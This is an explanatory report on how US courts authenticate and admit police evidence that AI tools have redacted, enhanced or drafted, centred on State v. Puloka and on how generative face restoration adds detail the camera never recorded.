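# Can police evidence redacted or edited by AI be trusted in court?

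## How courts test recordings and records, and what AI tools do to them

Police forces in the United States and Britain use machine-learning software to blur faces in body-camera video, black out names in case papers, sharpen poor images and draft reports from recorded audio. Each use produces a new file that differs from what the camera or the officer recorded. If the case goes to trial, a judge decides whether the jury may see the new file (its admissibility). If the judge allows it, the jury decides how much to believe it (its weight).

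In this report, the "original" is the unaltered file as the camera or officer first recorded it. An "edited copy" is any file made from the original by hiding parts of it, enhancing it or processing it in some other way.

US courts mostly test edited copies under general rules written long before AI editing tools existed. Federal trials use the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives their wording as of December 2024. Many states have similar rules.

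### Authentication

Before a jury can use an exhibit, the party offering it has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what that party says it is. Rule 901 requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding", so the judge need not believe that a video is genuine, as long as a reasonable juror could. Welty (2026), in *Authentication and Admissibility of Digital Evidence*, a guide to the law of North Carolina and the surrounding federal circuit, cites a state appeals court for the point that the burden "is not high". Any challenge the other side then raises affects how much weight the jury gives the exhibit.

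Courts usually admit body-camera video in one of two ways. A witness who was there, usually the officer, can testify that the video fairly and accurately shows what happened. If no eyewitness is available, someone can testify that the camera was working and that the file in court is its unaltered recording, which lawyers call the "silent witness" foundation. In North Carolina, Welty explains, footage admitted through an eyewitness only illustrates that person's testimony, while silent-witness footage is evidence in its own right. An edited copy is a poor fit for the silent-witness foundation, because the witness usually testifies that nobody altered the file.

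Courts have so far kept the low bar for authentication despite the arrival of convincing fakes. Maryland's highest court held in 2024 that existing methods of authentication were sufficient for video "at this time". In 2026, appeals courts in North Carolina and Iowa rejected challenges from defendants who suggested that a video might be fake or altered but had no evidence for it. An objector needs some reason to doubt the particular file. That reason is easier to find with an edited copy, because the party offering it concedes that software has changed it, and the dispute is then about how.

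How much a party has to prove also depends on what it claims. Johnson (2025) argues, against the usual view of courts and scholars, that Rule 901 requires proof only of the claims a party makes for its exhibit, not of every fact on which the exhibit's relevance depends. On that reading, a prosecutor who offers a video as the officer's footage with the bystanders' faces blurred has to prove only that, while one who offers an AI-sharpened still as a clearer view of the suspect is making a much bigger claim and has to prove much more.

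Rule 901 also lists examples of adequate proof. One that fits software, 901(b)(9), is evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. The drafters' notes, in the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), give X-rays as a familiar example and computers as a newer one. An X-ray shows a bone that no witness saw, so its accuracy depends on the machine. The notes add that authentication "by no means assures admission", since other rules may still keep the exhibit out.

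Lawyers seldom rely on this example, at least in cases that end in a written opinion. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, counts nineteen federal opinions on it between January 2020 and April 2026. In only two of them had the party offering the evidence used it. The essay also describes a dispute over whether 901(b)(9) belongs in the rule at all. The other examples concern identity, meaning whether a letter, voice or recording is what the party says it is. This one concerns accuracy, which is a question of reliability, and the rules otherwise leave reliability to the tests for expert evidence. Law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal the example. The committee that drafts the rules concedes that it is "an odd fit" but has left it in place.

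Even if a party proves beyond doubt that a certain AI program produced a sharpened image of a face on a certain day, this does not establish that the sharpened face looks like the person who stood in front of the camera.

The Connecticut Supreme Court spelled out what proof of a process might look like in *State of Connecticut v. Alfred Swinton* (2004), a murder case. The state had used a program called Lucis to bring out detail in an autopsy photograph of a bite mark. The court refused to treat the result as an ordinary photograph. The process revealed parts of the image that nobody could see before, and the judges could not be sure how far it had blurred the line between presenting evidence and creating it. They adopted six factors from a treatise:

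- the equipment is standard in the field and in good working order
- qualified people operated it
- they followed proper procedures for input and output
- the software is reliable
- the equipment was correctly programmed and operated
- the exhibit is the output in question

The court found the Lucis pictures admissible. The state's witness, a forensic scientist, had shown the jury each step on a laptop. The court said that other images, which laid Swinton's teeth over the bite mark in Adobe Photoshop, should have been excluded, but it upheld the conviction. More than a decade later DNA testing cleared Swinton, which shows that an image can meet every factor on the list and still support a false conclusion.

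Connecticut reserves this heavier test for processed images. In *State v. Melendez* (2009), the court held that the test did not apply to unmodified surveillance footage, and that it was enough for the camera operator to testify that the footage matched what he had watched.

### Hashes, certificates and logs

Many exhibits don't need a live witness to authenticate them. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) have let a qualified person sign a certificate instead, provided that the other side gets notice and a fair chance to challenge it. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and verified by "a process of digital identification".

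That process normally relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article in the journal Judicature, gives the example of a technician in San Diego who copies a suspect's phone, checks by hash that the copy is identical, and sends it to a colleague in Atlanta, who finds incriminating messages. Before 2017, both would have had to testify. Now the technician can provide a certificate instead, and only the colleague has to testify. The certificate establishes only authenticity, so the defendant can still object that a message is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as true.

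The chain of custody supports the certificate. It is the record of who held, opened or changed an item of evidence, and when. The idea is older than computers. The drafters' notes to Rule 901 give the example of seized drugs, where a witness accounts for their custody from the arrest through laboratory analysis to the trial.

Suppose an officer uploads a ten-minute body-camera video. The storage system computes a hash of the file and saves it with the time and the officer's name. At thirty frames a second, the video has 18,000 frames. Months later, a clerk uses a redaction tool to blur the face of a child who is in view for twenty seconds. The tool blurs 600 frames, but it probably rewrites the other 17,400 as well, because most editing software compresses the whole video again when it saves. The redacted copy's hash does not match the one saved at upload.

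The mismatch doesn't show what changed. A copy with one blurred face would fail to match, and so would a copy with a stranger's face pasted over the suspect's, or one merely saved in another format. The stored hash can still show that the original is the file the officer uploaded. It cannot show what happened between the recording and the upload, or whether the copy is accurate.

An audit trail ties the copy to the original by logging each processing step, with the tool, version, settings, user and time. Without that log, a defence expert would have to rely on someone's word about how the copy was made. For the blurring of the child's face, a useful entry would also give the hashes of the input and output files, and the frames and area that the tool blurred. The expert could then hash both files, check them against the log, and play them side by side to see whether the other 17,400 frames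 show the same events.

A force can use a certificate under Rule 902(14) to bring the original into court, because the hashes match. It cannot use that rule to present the blurred video as an identical copy. To introduce the blurred video, it would need either a witness or a certificate about the redaction process under Rule 902(13).

### Originals, duplicates and expert methods

Rule 1002 in principle requires a party to produce the original recording to prove what it contains, but Rules 1001 and 1003 relax this requirement considerably. For electronic data, Rule 1001 counts any printout or other readable output as an original if it accurately reflects the information. Under Rule 1003, a duplicate, meaning a counterpart that "accurately reproduces the original", is admissible to the same extent as the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using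 the duplicate would be unfair.

Courts have read those words broadly. In *United States v. Condry*, a federal judge accepted that filming one phone's screen with another could produce a duplicate if the party offering the second video showed that it was accurate. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic practitioners, cites a 2022 Montana ruling that treated stills from a video as duplicates even after enhancement in its 2025 guide, *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations*.

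The rules alone don't require a police force to keep its originals, either. If every original is lost or destroyed, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the content, unless the party offering it acted in bad faith. If a force routinely deletes raw footage and keeps the processed version, a court may well admit that version, and the defence will have nothing to compare it with.

Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, is much stricter than Rule 901. The party calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule's text has included this burden of proof since December 2023.

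Two older precedents supply the tests for methods. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), which several states still use, the judge considers whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Federal courts and most states now use *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), under which the judge considers general acceptance along with whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether it has a known error rate, and whether standards control its use. SWGDE tells image examiners to expect a direct question about their error rate. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended this review to technical experts and gave trial judges flexibility over which factors to apply.

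Rule 702 covers witness testimony, though, and a party can sometimes show a jury a program's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707, still a draft, would close that gap.

Rule 403 is the last test. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" makes this standard favor admitting evidence. The rule still matters for AI images, because a crisp picture can persuade a jury of far more than the camera captured.

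### Four kinds of edit

Which of these rules does the work depends on what the software did to the file.

Redaction removes faces, names or speech. Done properly, it adds only the blur or the black bar, so the legal question is whether what remains is misleading. Under Rule 1003, a court can refuse a duplicate as unfair. Under Rule 106, the other side can insist that the jury also hear any part of a statement that in fairness belongs with the part already in evidence. The threshold for unfairness is high. In *United States v. Rea* (1997), the defendant complained that the jury had seen twelve stills the prosecution chose instead of the whole tape, and the federal appeals court found no unfairness.

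Software that chooses what to redact can miss items it should hide or hide items it should leave visible, and testers measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of the items needing redaction that the tool caught. If a witness statement contains 40 names to hide and the tool hides 36, its recall is 90 per cent. Precision is the share of the tool's redactions that were needed. If the tool blacked out 45 passages to catch those 36 names, its precision is 80 per cent, and it hid nine passages unnecessarily. Low recall exposes people the force meant to protect. Low precision is worse for a court, because it withholds evidence from the jury, and someone who reads only the redacted copy can't tell which redactions were unnecessary.

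Conventional enhancement changes a picture by a fixed, published formula. Examples include brightening and bicubic resizing, which enlarges an image by computing each new pixel as a weighted average of the sixteen nearest old ones. Every value in the result comes from the file itself, and anyone with the same file, formula and settings can repeat the step. Such edits can still lose information, as when brightening turns pale detail white. The court must decide whether the result still accurately reproduces the original.

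The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Susan Anne Seifert* (2006) is a leading case on this kind of edit. A surveillance tape recovered from the ruins of a burnt building showed a dark figure where the fire began. Jack Hunter, a retired federal agent, converted the time-lapse tape to normal speed, enlarged one of its four camera views and discarded the other three. He then brightened the whole picture, with extra brightening for the suspect and the surrounding area. The defence objected that Hunter had kept no record of the changes and had made judgement calls. The court accepted that he had not saved a copy at each stage, but held that he had described every step in detail. He had also brightened the suspect and the surroundings together, which preserved their relative brightness. In *United States v. Seifert*, the trial judge had already rejected the argument that the enhanced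 tape was no longer an admissible recording.

*Seifert* is weaker support for AI tools than it may seem. The appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had clearly abused their discretion, which is a lenient test. The missing log did no harm because a person could recount the whole process from memory and answer questions about it.

Generative enhancement uses a trained model to predict detail that the camera did not record. Developers typically train the model on pairs of sharp and degraded pictures until it can turn the degraded version into something like the sharp one. When it enhances a blurred image from a car park camera, the added detail comes from patterns in the training pictures, not from the car park. Plausible content with no basis in the original is called a hallucination. An image enhanced this way is hard to describe as a duplicate, and the dispute moves to whether the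 method satisfies Rule 702 or *Frye* and whether the image should be excluded under Rule 403. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington State trial judge excluded a video enhanced this way.

Courts don't always reject a tool whose workings the witness can't explain. In *Swinton*, the witness admitted to not knowing the Lucis algorithm, and the court held that the programmer need not testify. Without an explanation, there has to be evidence from validation that the tool is accurate, which means testing it on material where the right answer is known, under conditions like those of the case. For a face-sharpening tool, testers could take clear photographs of known people, degrade them to the quality of the case footage, run the tool on them and count how often the output shows features that the person does not have.

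The testing in *Swinton* fell far short of this. The state's dental expert bit his own arm, and he and the forensic scientist compared a photograph of the mark with its enhanced version, which gave them a sample of one. The forensic scientist had seen no published error rates for the program. A court might reasonably accept so little testing for a tool that only adjusts contrast, but a model that generates new pixels needs much more.

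Generated text is the furthest of the four from the original. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative report. The report loses tone, pauses, and anything the officer saw that nobody said aloud. The model also adds sentences that no person wrote, and some of them may describe things that did not happen.

An AI-drafted police report raises an awkward legal question about whose statement it is. Hearsay rules apply to assertions by people, so machine-generated information falls outside them, as *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* explains. But the article's examples are connection logs and GPS stamps, whereas a police narrative repeats what people said and what an officer is supposed to have seen. Once the officer signs it, the prosecution will treat it as the officer's own account.

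Several evidence rules depend on how carefully the officer read the AI draft. Under Rule 602 a witness may testify only from personal knowledge. If an officer no longer remembers the events well enough, Rule 803(5) allows a party to read the report to the jury, but only if the officer made or adopted it while the memory was fresh and it accurately reflects what the officer knew. A report drafted by AI has to qualify as one the officer adopted. An officer may also reread the report before or during testimony to refresh a fading memory, and might by then remember the software's version of events. Rule 612 entitles the defence to see the writing the officer used and to cross-examine on it. The rule does not mention earlier drafts, so if the force saved only the signed report, the defence cannot find out which sentences the officer wrote.

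## State v. Puloka: a court excludes an AI-enhanced video

In 2021 Joshua Puloka shot and killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, a city south of Seattle. A bystander filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone and first shared the clip on Snapchat, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, a local television report. Prosecutors charged Puloka with three counts of murder. Puloka said he tried to calm a fight, eventually had to fire in self-defence, and killed his opponent and two bystanders without meaning to, according to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, a case summary for law students.

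The defence hired a videographer to sharpen the blurry clip with an AI program, and prosecutors objected. On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough of King County Superior Court kept the sharpened version from the jury. Several commentators believe this was the first US ruling on AI-enhanced video.

The defence offered the enhanced video, and the state argued that the AI tool was unreliable. No police force had processed the video, so the ruling bears on police footage only by analogy. The analogy is close, because the *Frye* test is the same for both sides. A judge who excludes such a video when a defendant facing life in prison offers it would have trouble explaining why a prosecutor may use one.

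### What the experts told the judge

McCullough held a hearing on whether the enhancement met the *Frye* standard. The original clip was already in evidence, so the dispute concerned only the enhanced copy.

The defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had worked with video since 1993 and called himself a videographer and filmmaker. He acknowledged having no forensic training. He had run the clip through Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that filmmakers use, and then through the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified that the original had low resolution, heavy motion blur and blocky edges, and that Topaz had scaled it up, added sharpness and definition, and smoothed the edges.

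On cross-examination, he did not know what videos Topaz's developers had used to train the program, or whether it contained generative AI. He agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary" and could not say whether any forensic video analyst used it. *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article by Resch for defence lawyers, reports that he also could not produce logs or export settings for the work.

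The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who teaches at the FBI National Academy. He had appeared in court about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence, according to Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka*, a summary that closely follows the judge's findings of fact.

Fredericks testified that Topaz had increased the number of pixels in each frame about sixteen times, using a method that no forensic video expert had reviewed. The program had both added and removed information, and had changed the shapes and colours of objects in the video.

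He also pointed out that Topaz's output no longer showed how the phone had stored each frame. To save space, a phone stores only some frames of a video whole and stores the others as changes from an earlier frame, or from both earlier and later ones. Part of the picture in those other frames may be left over from a neighbouring frame, so an analyst who wants to know exactly when a hand moved needs to know which kind of frame is on the screen. A conventional edit that saves a new file can lose this information too, and the remedy is to keep the original, which the court had.

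Fredericks contrasted this with three older ways of enlarging an image, called nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic. He said forensic analysts have used them for decades and can reproduce the results in several programs.

### Where the new pixels come from

With sixteen times as many pixels, a frame is four times as wide and four times as high. For example, a frame of 480 by 270 recorded pixels (129,600 in total) would grow to 1920 by 1080 (2,073,600), and fifteen of every sixteen pixels on the jury's screen would be new.

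The figure is less damning than it sounds, though Resch suggests that lawyers put it to the other side's expert. Bicubic resizing to the same size adds exactly as many pixels, and Fredericks counted it among the accepted methods. AI enhancement differs from bicubic resizing in where the new pixel values come from. The count can also miss the worst cases, since a program could redraw every pixel of a face without enlarging the picture.

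If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), making the picture four times as wide puts three new pixels between them.

| Method | The three new pixels | What sets their values |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 100, 100, 200 | a copy of the closest recorded pixel (the middle one is a tie) |
| Bilinear | 125, 150, 175 | a straight line between the two recorded pixels |
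| Bicubic | 120, 150, 180 | a smooth curve that also uses the next pixel on each side, here 100 and 200 |
| Learned upscaler | perhaps 100, 200, 200, or 40, 40, 200 | the recorded pixels nearby, combined with patterns from the training pictures |

Anyone with the original can check the first three rows by hand, though bicubic has two small complications. Programs don't all use the same constant in the bicubic formula, and with another common value the 120 becomes 123, so an analyst has to say which version they used. Bicubic can also produce values the camera never recorded. In a row of pixels reading 100, 100, 100, 200, the new pixel halfway between the second and third comes out at about 94, darker than any of its neighbours. Across a whole picture this gives sharp edges a faint halo. Analysts know about the halo and can calculate where it will appear.

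Each pixel in a camera records roughly the average light over a small area. It records 100 whether four finer pixels would have read 100 each or 40, 40, 160 and 160, so the recording alone can't show which scene was there. Bicubic resizing fills in the missing detail as if the scene varied smoothly. A learned upscaler instead fills in whatever usually went with similar patches in its training pictures. A patch that looks like the edge of a sleeve will probably become a clean edge, while one that looks like a cord or a strap may become a dark line. In a blurry video of a shooting, the smudge at the end of someone's arm could come out as an empty hand, a phone or a gun.

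A well-trained upscaler can still be closer to the truth on average than bicubic resizing, the baseline researchers commonly use. But a juror can see the blur that bicubic resizing leaves, while a learned upscaler can draw sharp, wrong details that nothing in the picture marks as mistakes. Learned upscaling also has a built-in tradeoff, because restorations that look more realistic tend to be less certain.

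Fredericks' strongest evidence was that the shapes and colours had changed. The sixteenfold figure got most of the attention but is much weaker evidence.

### The ruling

McCullough found that using AI to enhance video for a criminal trial was a novel technique, so under *Frye* the defence had to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepted it.

The ruling depended heavily on whose acceptance of Topaz counted. Topaz had many users among professional video makers, but Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, a law firm's commentary on the case, notes that this commercial success did not persuade the judge. He held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts, and the defence could not show that they accepted the software.

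The choice seems right, for the reason Fredericks gave. Filmmakers want a picture that looks good, and a program that replaces a blurred hand with a convincing one gives them that. But the choice is uncomfortable, because SWGDE, the standards body whose cautions about AI enhancement Fredericks cited, draws its members from federal, state and local law enforcement agencies. If acceptance in that community is the test, a defendant with a useful new tool needs the approval of a profession that works largely for the prosecution. The judge could have looked to a third group, the computer scientists who design upscaling models and review each other's papers. That probably would not have helped Puloka, since those papers don't establish that a company's proprietary product is reliable.

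McCullough found that forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed Topaz, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had no appeals court decision approving AI-enhanced video in any trial, no article supporting its use in court and no validation tests.

He excluded the video under two other rules as well, so it would have been kept out even if it had passed *Frye*. Washington's Rule 702 requires the evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury, and he found that the video was neither. Under Rule 403, he found that the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighed the video's value. He wrote that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened" but represents what the model "thinks" should be there. He also expected a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

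The court could more easily exclude the enhanced video because the jury could still see the original, which was blurry but usable. Another defence expert, Matt Nodel, could base his testimony on it. Duane Morris suggests that a court might decide differently if it had no alternative, or if a witness could explain the tool better.

Having no alternative is probably not a good reason to accept an AI-enhanced video. The worse the original, the more a court would gain from a good enhancement, but the more of that enhancement has to come from the training pictures, which makes it less trustworthy.

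The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. On 21 June the judge sentenced him to life without parole. A trial court's evidence ruling does not bind other courts, but lawyers and commentators now cite *Puloka* as the leading case on the subject.

### Would a better-documented tool get in?

Only some of McCullough's reasons for excluding the video would still apply if a company sold an upscaler with a frozen version, let users fix the random seed (the number from which a program derives its random choices), and published thorough tests.

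The complaint about reproducibility would mostly disappear. Resch explains that AI tools that rely on random numbers can give different results when someone runs the same video twice. With the same version, seed and settings, an outside analyst should get the same file, or nearly the same, since different graphics processors round numbers differently. But a proprietary model could still be run only in the company's own software, whereas Fredericks valued bicubic resizing partly because independent programs produce the same picture. An operator could also try fifty seeds and bring the most helpful result to court. Resch advises lawyers to ask whether there were other attempts and why the expert chose this one. A log of every run would show any other attempts.

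None of this bears on accuracy. A model that turns a phone into a gun will do it every time on the same seed.

Published tests would answer the complaint about peer review if forensic analysts had reviewed them and the test footage resembled the video in the case. For a video like Puloka's, researchers could film staged scuffles with actors holding phones, keys or replica guns, degrade the footage, and count how often the tool changed the object in an actor's hand. They would need many clips, because even 200 without a mistake would show only that the error rate was probably below about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

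Opacity is harder to deal with because it involves two problems. The first is that Racherbaeumer did not know basic facts about the tool he used, which a better witness or a more forthcoming company could fix. The second is that nobody, including the developers, can explain step by step why a large model made one pixel dark and the next one light. Resch cites the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argue that where a person's liberty is at stake, courts should accept only "glass box" systems that people can inspect and interpret. If they are right, courts should reject video enhanced by a learned upscaler, however well it has been tested.

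The court in *Swinton* was less strict about the bite-mark program, but that program only brought out contrast already in the photograph. For a tool that adds objects and edges, the tests would have to measure the particular detail in dispute, and good overall results would not be enough.

General acceptance would come last, since a field may take years to accept a tool that already works. A *Daubert* court would weigh a published error rate directly, so a federal judge could admit video from the same upscaler while a Washington judge still excluded it.

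Rule 403 would remain a serious obstacle. When the jury already has the original, an enhancement adds value only where it shows something the original does not, and jurors have only the model to rely on for those details. Better documentation would shorten the trial within a trial, but jurors could still mistake the sharper version for the original recording.

### The "not a duplicate" argument

Resch warns lawyers against turning first to the rule that requires the original when they challenge an enhanced video. The other side will answer that it satisfied the rule by producing the original file and that the enhanced version is only a duplicate or a visual aid, and judges often agree.

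Resch recommends that a lawyer objecting to the exhibit argue that it is not a duplicate. A duplicate has to reproduce the original accurately, but a generative upscaler adds detail that the camera did not record and discards some that it did. On this argument, the output is a computer-generated reconstruction, so it can't be admitted under Rule 1003, which makes duplicates easy to admit. The party offering it has to justify it some other way, most naturally as expert evidence, and the judge has to consider whether the method is reliable. Resch adds that the objecting lawyer should make clear that the raw footage can stay in evidence.

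The argument is sound, but Resch rests much of it on the sixteenfold figure, and that reasoning would also rule out bicubic enlargement to the same size. It might also rule out the enhanced stills in *United States v. Fisher*, the 2022 Montana ruling, if they had been enlarged, yet the judge there asked only whether they were still accurate. An objector would have a stronger case by comparing the two versions side by side and pointing to an object whose shape has changed, as Fredericks did.

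The party offering the video may then offer it instead as a visual aid, which helps jurors follow the evidence but is not evidence itself. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that courts should treat AI video this way, and compared it with the reconstructed scenes that lawyers use to show how an accident might have happened. In federal trials, Rule 107 has governed such aids since December 2024. The judge weighs an aid's usefulness against the danger of misleading the jury, and jurors normally cannot take it into deliberations.

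A party can still offer an AI-enhanced video as an illustrative aid, but courts should allow this only in narrow circumstances. Jurors can see that an animated reconstruction is an animation and know that someone made it. An AI-enhanced video looks like better footage of the same event, even when it is admitted only as an aid. A judge who allows one could reasonably require the party to label every frame and show the original alongside it. An aid also has to illustrate other evidence. If an eyewitness had described a gun in the hand of Puloka's opponent, for example, a drawing of it could help jurors picture that testimony. If the gun appeared only in the enhanced video, the video would be supplying new evidence instead of illustrating testimony.

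### Other rulings on enhanced recordings

Courts have long accepted conventional enhancement. A November 2025 SWGDE list of rulings that support it consists of *Fisher*; *Seifert*, the Eighth Circuit case about the brightened surveillance tape; and *Commonwealth v. Auker* (1996), in which a Pennsylvania court approved testimony from a Chevrolet representative who had used enhanced images to identify a vehicle's make and model. SWGDE compiled the list to help examiners defend their work, so it would not be expected to include rulings that went the other way.

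There is very little law on generative enhancement. Resch found no published US decision, as of December 2025, that approved a generatively enhanced video as trial evidence, and none that contradicted *Puloka*. According to Newman's *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (2024), leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expect that courts may accept similar technology as it improves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig predicts in *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* that judges will keep excluding such videos until they learn more about what goes into the models.

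In 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals ruled in a case involving a different kind of AI video. It upheld a manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the trial judge had relied on an AI likeness of the dead man addressing the court. *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* (CBS News) and *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* (Bontke, 2026) report that his family had made the video for the sentencing. Nobody offered it as a record of events.

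Juries can see AI-enhanced recordings despite the lack of published approvals. In Florida in 2023, a year before *Puloka*, one played a key role in a criminal retrial that ended in a conviction, according to Visual Evidence Lab's *Video's Day in Court*, a 2025 report from the University of Colorado Boulder. Nobody at that trial raised *Frye* or *Daubert*. Judges usually rule on evidence only when a party objects, so a trial like that leaves no decision to cite. The lab also notes that US courts have no searchable database of video exhibits, and nobody can say how many similar trials there have been.

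To object, lawyers also need to know that someone used AI. Resch lists signs they can look for, such as waxy skin with no grain, and tattoos or lettering that change shape between frames because the program predicts them anew in each one. Light AI processing may leave no visible trace, so a video without these signs may still have been enhanced. It is more reliable to request the original file and the project files, and to compare the exhibit with an ordinary bicubic enlargement of the same frames.

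## AI restoration of faces: how it works and how it errs

Topaz, the program used in *Puloka*, sharpens any kind of video. Other AI tools work only on faces, and they are more tempting for police because a detective can run the sharpened face through a face-recognition system to get names. Those names are useful only if the sharpened face resembles the person filmed.

### How a model sharpens a face

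An early example is GFP-GAN, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) at the Chinese company Tencent introduced in *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior*. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures of faces, while the other tries to tell those pictures from real photographs. Training continues until the generator can produce convincing pictures of people who do not exist. Researchers call what the generator has learned about how faces look a "prior" because it is learned before the generator is given the blurred picture.

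A restorer of this type comes together roughly like this:

1. Developers train a generator on sharp photographs of faces, or take one that already exists.
2. They damage copies of sharp photographs by computer, with blur, shrinking, noise and compression, which gives them pairs of bad and good pictures.
3. They attach a network that reads the bad picture and steers the generator with what it finds.
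4. They compare the output with the good picture and adjust the networks to reduce the difference, many times over.
5. A user feeds in a blurred face that has no good version. The reading network extracts what it can, and the generator supplies the rest.

The steering works at several scales. *GAN Prior Embedded Network for Blind Face Restoration in the Wild* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar tool, in which the deeper layers of the reading network control the overall structure of the face and the shallower layers control local detail and background. Some older methods searched separately for a generated face that fitted each picture, whereas GFP-GAN restores the face in one pass. Many newer tools use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the blurred picture, but they also rely on a learned prior.

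The restored image has to fit the blurred picture and also look like a face. More faces fit a heavier blur, so the one the user sees depends more on the prior, meaning what the model has learned about how faces usually look.

Suppose a suspect has a small scar on the chin, and the picture is so blurred that it would look the same without the scar. If one in a hundred training faces has such a scar, a smooth chin is the best guess, and the model will usually draw one. That guess is right for 99 people in 100 but wrong for this suspect. Scars, moles and crooked teeth help identify people because they are rare, which is also why the model tends to remove them.

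### What realism costs

An AI tool that makes restored faces look real loses some accuracy by doing so, and better engineering can't remove all of that loss. Suppose a hidden number is equally likely to be +1 or -1, and the evidence gives no hint which. Always guessing 0 gives the lowest average squared error, which is 1, but 0 is never the true value. A tool that must give a realistic answer has to guess +1 or -1, which raises the average squared error to 2.

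A cautious restorer answers 0 every time. The true number is always 1 or −1, so the restorer is always off by 1, and its mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) is 1. Anyone who knows the possible values can see that 0 is a compromise, like a blur in a restored face.

When the true value is equally likely to be +1 or -1, a realistic restorer picks between them at random. Half the time it is exactly right, and half the time it is off by 2, which squares to 4, so its mean squared error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Its answers look just like true values, but its error is double that of a restorer that always answers 0. A restorer that always answers +1 also has a mean squared error of 2.

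Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The "inherent uncertainty" of a restoration problem is the information that the damage destroyed and no method can recover. They proved that a perfectly realistic restorer, meaning one whose outputs have the same distribution as the possible originals of the damaged picture, has at least twice that uncertainty.

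The paper measures uncertainty by entropy power, which describes how widely the errors are spread, rather than by mean squared error as in the toy case. For a single value whose errors follow a bell curve, entropy power is just the variance. Suppose the true brightness of a pixel, given the blurred reading, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 levels. The best cautious guess has an error variance of 100. A perfectly realistic restorer has an error variance of 200, so its typical error rises from 10 levels to about 14. The paper also proves that, for a restorer with no systematic bias, the mean squared error per pixel is at least as large as the entropy power.

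Uncertainty rises steeply as realism nears perfection, and more steeply for pictures with more pixels. Cohen and colleagues also compared a range of enlarging methods on ordinary photographs they had shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. No method combined high realism with low uncertainty. The photographs were not specifically of faces, but the proof doesn't depend on the subject.

A court could easily give this theorem too much weight, because the uncertainty inherent in the degraded image matters more than the doubling. Twice a small uncertainty is still small, so a slightly blurred passport photograph will be restored well enough.

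This is easier to see with number plates than with faces. Suppose three characters on a blurred plate could each be one of two, such as 8 or B, so that eight plates fit the image equally well. Bicubic enlargement leaves those characters blurred, and a witness can still list the eight possibilities. A restorer that produces realistic images shows one sharp plate, which has a one-in-eight chance of being right and, if wrong, may belong to an innocent driver.

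Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a restorer which always gives the same output for the same input becomes extremely sensitive to tiny changes in that input as it approaches perfect realism. Two nearly identical video frames could therefore produce different faces. A defence expert could test for this by restoring neighbouring frames separately. If the faces differ, the restoration is a guess. If they agree, that proves less, since the same prior may have pushed every frame towards the same wrong face.

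### Tests on face-recognition software

Face-recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score passes a threshold, the system reports a match. Researchers can therefore restore a known person's face and check whether the software still identifies that person. Recent tests of this kind have produced conflicting results.

The most favourable study comes from the University of Bradford and Dubai Police, and Dubai Police funded it. Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, damaged one photograph of each of 3,000 people in seven ways and tested whether the face recognition system ArcFace could still match it to another photograph of the same person. ArcFace succeeded in 29.1 per cent of attempts with the damaged photographs and in 84.5 per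 cent after a diffusion model had restored them. The rate rose from 4.8 to 90.5 per cent for one common type of blur, but reached only 52.4 per cent for repeated JPEG compression.

These figures deserve less trust than the stated sample of 24,000 attempts suggests. The paper gives a success rate before and after restoration for each of the seven kinds of damage, and all fourteen rates are whole multiples of one twenty-first, such as 4.8 per cent (1/21), 52.4 per cent (11/21) and 90.5 per cent (19/21). Rates based on 21 pictures would always fit this pattern, but it would be extremely unlikely with 3,000 pictures for each kind of damage. The 84.5 per cent average also includes the undamaged pictures, which scored 100 per cent. Because the researchers paired pictures of the same person, the test gives little evidence about how often a restored face matches a stranger.

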